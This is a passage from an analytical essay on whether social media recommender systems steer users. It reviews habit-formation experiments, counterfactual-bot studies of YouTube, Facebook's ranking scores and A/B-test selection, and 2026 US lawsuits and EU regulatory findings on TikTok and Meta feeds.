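Effects on use could last longer than effects on mood if using an app becomes a habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for this in *Digital Addiction* without altering any feed. In 2020, they ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults and looked at their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers (described in their policy brief, *Digital addiction*). They paid some people to cut their use for a limited time and let some set limits on their own future screen time.

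People who had received the temporary payments kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The option to set limits also reduced use substantially. The economists took this as a sign of self-control problems, because people with full control over their scrolling would have had no reason to restrict themselves. Using a model built from these findings, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, a figure that depends on the model as well as the data. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) later emphasize that habit makes the problem worse over time, because giving in today makes tomorrow's urge stronger.

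How much habit adds depends on how much of one week's extra use carries over to the next. In an invented example, a new ranking adds 10 minutes of use every week, and 30% of any extra use carries over. The extra use is then 10 minutes in the first week, 13 in the second and 13.9 in the third, and it levels off at

10 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14.3 minutes a week

A one-week test would miss almost a third of the final effect. If the company then restored the old ranking, the extra use would be 4.3 minutes in the next week and 1.3 in the week after. The ranker in this example could be entirely myopic, because the delayed effect comes from the user. But if the company chose between rankings using month-long tests, the delayed effect would count in favour of the new one.

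Habit might also explain why the gain in Kuaishou's retention test built up over several months. But Allcott and colleagues did not vary the ranking, so they can't say how much a particular recommender adds to the habit, and a messaging app without a recommender could be habit-forming too.

Their findings weaken one reassuring feature of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which users quit once the app makes them worse off. Participants paid too little attention to habit formation and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Such people may keep opening an app well after they would have quit in the model.

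### Automated viewers on YouTube

Critics have long suspected that YouTube leads viewers towards extreme videos, and two kinds of study have given different answers. Researchers who tracked what people watched over many months found that, on average, consumption of radical videos did not rise over time or within a session, and that it closely matched what the same people read elsewhere on the web. This suggests that viewers already had these tastes, but viewing records don't include the recommendations that viewers ignored. Researchers who had automated accounts, or people with instructions, click on recommendations by a fixed rule found that the recommendations were politically biased. This method can't show what viewers would have watched without the recommender.

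Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories from records of Americans' desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022. Heavy viewers of far-right channels accounted for 93 of these, but only about 1% of all histories in the full sample.

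For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three let YouTube decide. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage. The researchers gave each video a score for its political leaning, with 0 as neutral and positive numbers for the right, and calculated

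viewer's own preference = average score of the person's videos − average score of the recommended videos

A negative value of this number would mean that the recommender pushed people further right than they would go by themselves. The number was positive for all three rules, with a baseline of 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would widen the gap by almost one standard deviation of the scores (0.08). The recommender was therefore most moderate, compared with the viewer's own choices, for the people who watched the most extreme material. It made little difference for centrists. Accounts that followed far-left viewers gave similar results.

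The recommendations also did not become more extreme as the accounts watched more videos. The gap was the same at the sixtieth video as at the first, which is evidence against the popular idea that each click leads viewers to more extreme content.

In a second experiment, accounts first copied the viewing history of a far-right viewer and then that of a centrist. About 30 videos after the switch, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist's, whether the account had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos beforehand. The homepage changed more slowly, particularly after the longer history, and still offered a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. A ranker frozen after training would also react this way, so the speed of the reaction is not evidence that the system pursues a goal.

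Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that preferences have mostly determined what people watch, at least since 2019. That year, YouTube changed its algorithm and claimed a 50% to 70% cut in watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation. Nobody can now test the earlier algorithm. The researchers also note that their records cover only desktop computers, that the accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and that each video received its channel's score.

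A deeper problem is that the viewers' own choices are not independent of the recommender. The real viewers had clicked on some of YouTube's recommendations during the period on record, and probably for years before it. If those recommendations had changed their tastes, the calculation would count the change as the viewers' own preference. The automated accounts have no tastes to change. The study therefore measures whether YouTube offers people more extreme videos than they now choose, but not whether it helped shape their tastes. The trial by Gauthier and colleagues is better designed for the second question because it measured real people before and after.

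Milder recommendations for far-right viewers also don't prove that a recommender is harmless. The learner simulated by Kasirzadeh and Evans hardened partisans' views by first showing them posts from the opposing side. But it switched to partisan posts within 30 steps, while the YouTube accounts saw no such switch in 60 videos. A simpler explanation is that a recommender draws on what many people watch, and most people don't watch far-right videos.

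### What outsiders cannot test

All these experiments altered the feeds of a few thousand people at most. The participants' friends kept posting as before, and so did politicians and professional creators, since almost none of their readers had seen the change. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, because less hostile users share less hostile posts and creators adjust to whatever the ranking rewards. But people might also get around such a change by going elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research on the closure of Parler, a right-wing social network, which found that users replaced its conspiratorial content with similar material from other sources. If a recommender and its users form one social machine, as Cristianini and colleagues argue, an experiment on individuals measures only part of it.

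Platforms also change their algorithms. X could have done so during the seven-week trial in 2023 without the researchers knowing, and it has since released code for a newer system. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, so a result from X in 2023 can't be assumed to hold for TikTok, or even for X today.

None of the studies shows that a recommender plans, and larger samples would not help, because the studies measure only the recommender's outputs or their effects on people, not how it chooses what to show. A ranker that optimizes only for the next click and happens to change opinions could produce exactly the same trial results as a system that changes opinions to get later clicks.

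An outsider would struggle to run Kenton and colleagues' test, which alters only the later effects of recommendations, with automated accounts, because a recommender learns from all its users. Half of the accounts would click more on a topic after seeing it a few times, and the other half would react to the first showings in the same way but never start clicking more. A far-sighted recommender that learned only from these accounts would come to show the topic earlier and more often to the half whose clicks increase. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues had a little over 150 accounts on YouTube, which had 2.6 billion users, so nothing their accounts did could noticeably affect what its models learned.

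Another sign of steering would be the system giving up immediate clicks to gain more later. Detecting this requires the ranker's forecasts for the posts it did not show, but the browser extensions record only the posts that reach the screen. The company has those forecasts and can also retrain its ranker on altered data, so it could run both tests.

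## Internal documents, published code and court records on who chooses the means

Outsiders learn how companies make decisions about their rankers mainly from leaked papers, published code and lawsuits. These records bear on the objection that the software chooses nothing important because people at the company set the goal and pick the means.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The stated aim was to show people more from friends and family and less from media outlets and brands. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan pieced the score together from the company's public descriptions and from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. The score started from the usual weighted sum of predicted reactions, with weights that engineers set by hand, and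 adjusted it for how close the user was to whoever posted:

MSI score = affinity × weighted sum

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brand's post has a weighted sum of 1.2 and an affinity of 0.3, while a cousin's post has a weighted sum of 0.5 and an affinity of 1. Multiplying the sum by the affinity gives 0.36 for the brand's post and 0.5 for the cousin's, so the cousin's post ranks first.

A good model's predictions would already reflect whether this user reacts more to cousins than to brands, so the affinity term does not improve them. Narayanan thinks Facebook added the term to favor friends and family even if that reduced immediate engagement, hoping to satisfy users in the long term, which the model could not measure. If he is right, people rather than the ranker made that trade-off.

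Contrary to the aim, posts that provoked outrage and division were gaining reach, and Facebook found in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and other harmful material. One likely reason is that a reshare counted thirty times as much as a like, presumably to identify posts that were about to go viral and spread them further. In 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the comment weight high.

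That cut may not have helped much. In the example of two posts at the start, the same cut did not change their order because comments still had so much weight. Divisive posts reliably get comments, and a former Fox News social media producer said the outlet published them on purpose for that reason. Narayanan suspects that the 2020 fix backfired as the 2018 change had, but he says nobody can know without more internal documents. Few of the leaked documents date from after the first half of 2020.

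People at Facebook therefore chose the aim, which reactions counted, the weights and the fixes, but they did not choose to promote outrage. The model learned which posts drew heavily weighted reactions, and publishers learned to write such posts.

### Little psychology, little control

Narayanan observes that rankers contain very little knowledge of psychology. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but their expertise goes into the design of the apps, while a ranker only looks for patterns in records of behavior. Narayanan's example is advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that if 0.1% click on a disgusting one, perhaps out of morbid curiosity, the system counts it as a success and does not account for the people who leave the page in disgust.

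This weakens the case for calling a ranker an agent. Leading a person by stages towards a new taste takes some knowledge of how people change, whether learned or built in, and a ranker trained on the next click has learned only what similar people clicked on next. Burr and colleagues would answer that a program can exploit a weakness without representing it, and the earwax advertisements are a good example. But they exploit a reaction that was already common in the click data, which is much easier than working out how to reach a distant goal.

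Narayanan also observes that engineers have little control over what their rankers do to a platform. His main example is MSI. He also simulated a post spreading through a network and reduced the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction hardly changed how many people the post reached, while a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. An engineer who had tried only the smaller reduction would have badly misjudged the effect of the larger one.

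Engineers also leave many decisions to the data on principle. Narayanan imagines someone proposing that Facebook favor work-related posts during working hours. An engineer might reply that if users wanted this, the algorithm would already have learned it. Such systems do learn patterns that nobody asked for. When some Black users of Netflix complained that a film's thumbnail showed two minor characters who were Black, the company replied that it does not ask users their race. Narayanan sees no contradiction between the two, because a system can infer something close to race from viewing histories.

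This second observation supports the claim of agency, because the objection that people choose the means assumes they know what means their settings will produce. Facebook's engineers chose a weight for reshares and learned about the resulting outrage later. However, poor human control does not prove that the ranker is in control. Narayanan compares platforms to road traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down, and nobody considers a traffic jam an agent. He thinks platforms' effects arise from users and algorithms together, which is close to Cristianini and colleagues' idea of a social machine.

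*A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) attributes more to the designers. Edelson and two colleagues, including Haugen, studied dozens of patents, papers, leaked design documents and company posts about five platforms. They concluded that a feed's output depends heavily on its goals and on the choices designers make to reach them. For example, people tend to end intense experiences sooner, so a platform that maximizes viewing time, such as YouTube, tends to recommend milder material.

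YouTube's history fits both accounts. Until 2012 it ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails, many of them sexualized, spread across the site. The company then switched to expected viewing time. The ranking goal strongly affected what people saw, but the company corrected it only after the harm was visible.

### What the published code shows

Twitter released the code of its recommender on March 31, 2023. Narayanan's analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute found an engagement predictor of the kind most large platforms use. The code showed which kinds of reaction the system predicted but not how much each one counted, because it did not include the weights. X's May 2026 release describes a newer ranker that also predicts reactions to each post separately.

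Both releases support the view that a feed ranker is a predictor, since neither describes anything that plans a sequence of posts for its later effect on the user. But the code doesn't show why a weight has the value it has. An engineer may have chosen it by reasoning about what the feed should reward, or the company may have tested several values on users and kept the one that brought the most users back. Choosing weights by such tests could give a one-step predictor a long-term aim that doesn't appear in its code.

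### The company as an outer loop

Teams usually run an A/B test on each change to a ranker and count how many people open the app on a given day. If the number rises, the team keeps the change and builds the next one on it. Even if each ranker is trained only on users' next reactions, over the years the company accumulates changes that bring people back, whether through better posts or stronger habits.

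Small effects can add up quickly. Suppose a team tests 100 changes a year, cannot guess in advance which will help, and keeps the half that test positive. The true effects on return visits average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. If the tests were perfect, the changes kept would add 0.08% each on average, or about 4% over the year. If the error in each test were as large as the effects themselves, the total would still be about 2.8%. This could happen without any engineer designing a feed to be habit-forming or any ranker optimizing for anything beyond the next click.

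The best documented case of such selection is from early 2021. Facebook surveyed users and trained models to classify posts as "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts with greater reach were more likely to be bad. The first model the company tried reduced objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one. The test result on return visits therefore limited how far Facebook pursued a goal that its own staff had adopted. Meta's automatic search over the settings of Explore is further evidence of such selection. The retention gains published by Kuaishou and Pinterest show that changes to ranking can affect return visits enough for selection to act on them.

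The Facebook case is not enough to support the argument. People who opened the app less often may have missed posts they already liked, so the case does not show that selection favored a feed that changes its users. The staff also knew about the conflict and settled for the weaker model anyway, so they chose the means themselves. The argument is about effects that nobody designed, and if nobody noticed them either, they are unlikely to appear in a company's documents.

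The loop also misses long-term effects, because a test measures only what happens before it ends. A change that raised visits by 0.1% in the month of the test and lowered them by 0.3% from the sixth month on would pass. Facebook saw such a reversal in a year-long test of notifications, where engagement first rose and then fell. Narayanan points out that even a test lasting years would miss some harms. If a feed damages democracy, it does so for the control group too, so the two groups might quit at the same rate, and the loop would then select neither for nor against the harm. Unlike population-based training, the loop can only keep or reject what engineers propose.

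Several findings would count against the argument. A company could keep a small group of users on last year's version. If the gains from its tests added up to 4% but that group came back as often as everyone else, the tests would have been selecting changes based on noise. If there was a real gap in return visits but it closed soon after both groups got the same version, that would point to better matching, as it would in Kuaishou's retention test. Launch records could also show that teams often rejected changes that raised return visits, or accepted ones that lowered them. MSI's affinity term may be an example, since Facebook appears to have accepted some loss of engagement for it.

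### Whose choice a feed is under American law

In the United States, it matters legally whether a person or a program chose what appears in a feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The majority treated a feed compiled under a platform's own content rules as protected expression, but did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave.

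In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that if people decide to remove a certain kind of post and build an algorithm to find it, the algorithm carries out their choice, and the First Amendment protects that choice even if software does most of the deleting. She suggested, without settling the question, that the answer might be different for an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

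MSI has elements of both types. People decided that the feed should favor friends over brands, but they left the choice among a friend's posts to prediction. The neutrality that Narayanan describes moves a feed towards Barrett's second type, because engineers who defer to predicted engagement have no message for the algorithm to carry out. This does not make the algorithm an agent, since a feed that expresses nobody's views may still be an ordinary tool.

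The companies also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. It is disputed whether the law covers recommendations. Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label* describes *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm put videos of the "Blackout Challenge", a self-asphyxiation trend, on her For You page. A federal appeals court allowed claims against TikTok, reasoning that its recommendations were the company's own expression and not only the speech of the people who made the videos.

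Under these two lines of reasoning, a company that describes its feed as its own editorial work strengthens its claim to free speech but weakens its defense under Section 230. Claiming that the feed only predicts what users want has the opposite effect.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach a jury in the Los Angeles court concerned a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube when she was young. According to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, her side blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay and recommendation systems that kept selecting material to hold her attention.

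In a pretrial order, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) allowed Meta to argue that the content K.G.M. viewed had caused her injuries. She also found evidence that features that draw users into compulsive viewing had been a substantial factor in those injuries. The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial* reports that she distinguished features related to publishing, which Section 230 might protect, from other features such as the timing of notifications and "engagement loops".

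Ranking is hard to place in that scheme because choosing which posts to show resembles publishing, but choosing them to keep someone scrolling resembles an engagement loop. Tech Brew's *What will social media look like in the future?* (2026) lists algorithmic recommendations among the design features the case targeted.

On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). The damages came to $6 million, of which Meta owed 70%. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial, so the jury made no finding about TikTok's feed.

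The verdict as reported covers design and operation as a whole, and does not separate the harm caused by ranking from the harm caused by autoplay or endless scrolling. The jury instructions made ranking's share harder to determine. When Kuhl refused a new trial in June, she noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Because a ranker's entire output is a selection of content, jurors could consider that a system had picked videos to keep K.G.M. watching, but not which videos it had picked.

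Both companies planned to appeal. According to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the appeal will probably depend partly on whether Section 230 extends to recommendation algorithms, so a higher court may have to address ranking directly.

Two other American cases in 2026 also produced no finding on ranking. New Mexico's claim did concern the recommender itself. The state alleged that Instagram's algorithms had recommended the accounts of would-be abusers to children, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies' accountability*. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that it found the company had misled users about safety. In September, TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama by agreeing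 to pay at least $100 million and to limit teenagers' use.

### The European Commission and the ranker itself

European Union regulators have come closer to isolating ranking. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own design. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender together. It faulted TikTok for disregarding possible signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app. Companies can count a rise in app opens as a success in their tests, and Facebook had weakened its "bad for the world" model to keep that number from falling.

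In July, the European Commission made a similar case against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It asked the company to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the legal basis of that step contestable. The Commission is separately investigating whether Meta's recommenders draw minors into "rabbit holes", meaning long runs of similar and possibly harmful posts.

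The European Commission first reached that question with TikTok. On November 6, 2026, its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objected to the ranking itself. It said that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. A senior EU official quoted in AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) said the February findings had focused on features like notifications, while the new ones were about the algorithm.

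The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express choice to see less of something. Someone who presses "not interested" on weight-loss videos but keeps watching them will keep getting them. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the system follows the impulsive self over the reflective one. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on stated preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal.

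That would be a large change. Platforms rely on viewing data because they have so much of it. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who said in 2016 that they trained on watches instead of thumbs-up ratings because they had orders of magnitude more watches.

These findings are preliminary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026), TikTok called them "fundamentally inaccurate". The company can respond before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's annual revenue.

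Even if the Commission confirms its findings, they would not show that TikTok's system plans. A ranker that predicts only the next reaction would produce the loop the Commission describes, because a person who watches one sad video is more likely to watch another. The Commission does not claim that the feed gives up viewing time now to gain more later. It objects to how much each signal counts, which the company can change.

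*Beyond possessive agency*, a legal study of YouTube and TikTok, argues that agency on these platforms arises between users and algorithms, and that European and British law wrongly treats it as something an individual possesses. This criticism applies only partly to the November finding, which describes a loop that needs both the user's watching and the feed's response. But the finding makes TikTok alone responsible for assessing and interrupting the loop, whether the user, the ranker or the company's own testing started it.
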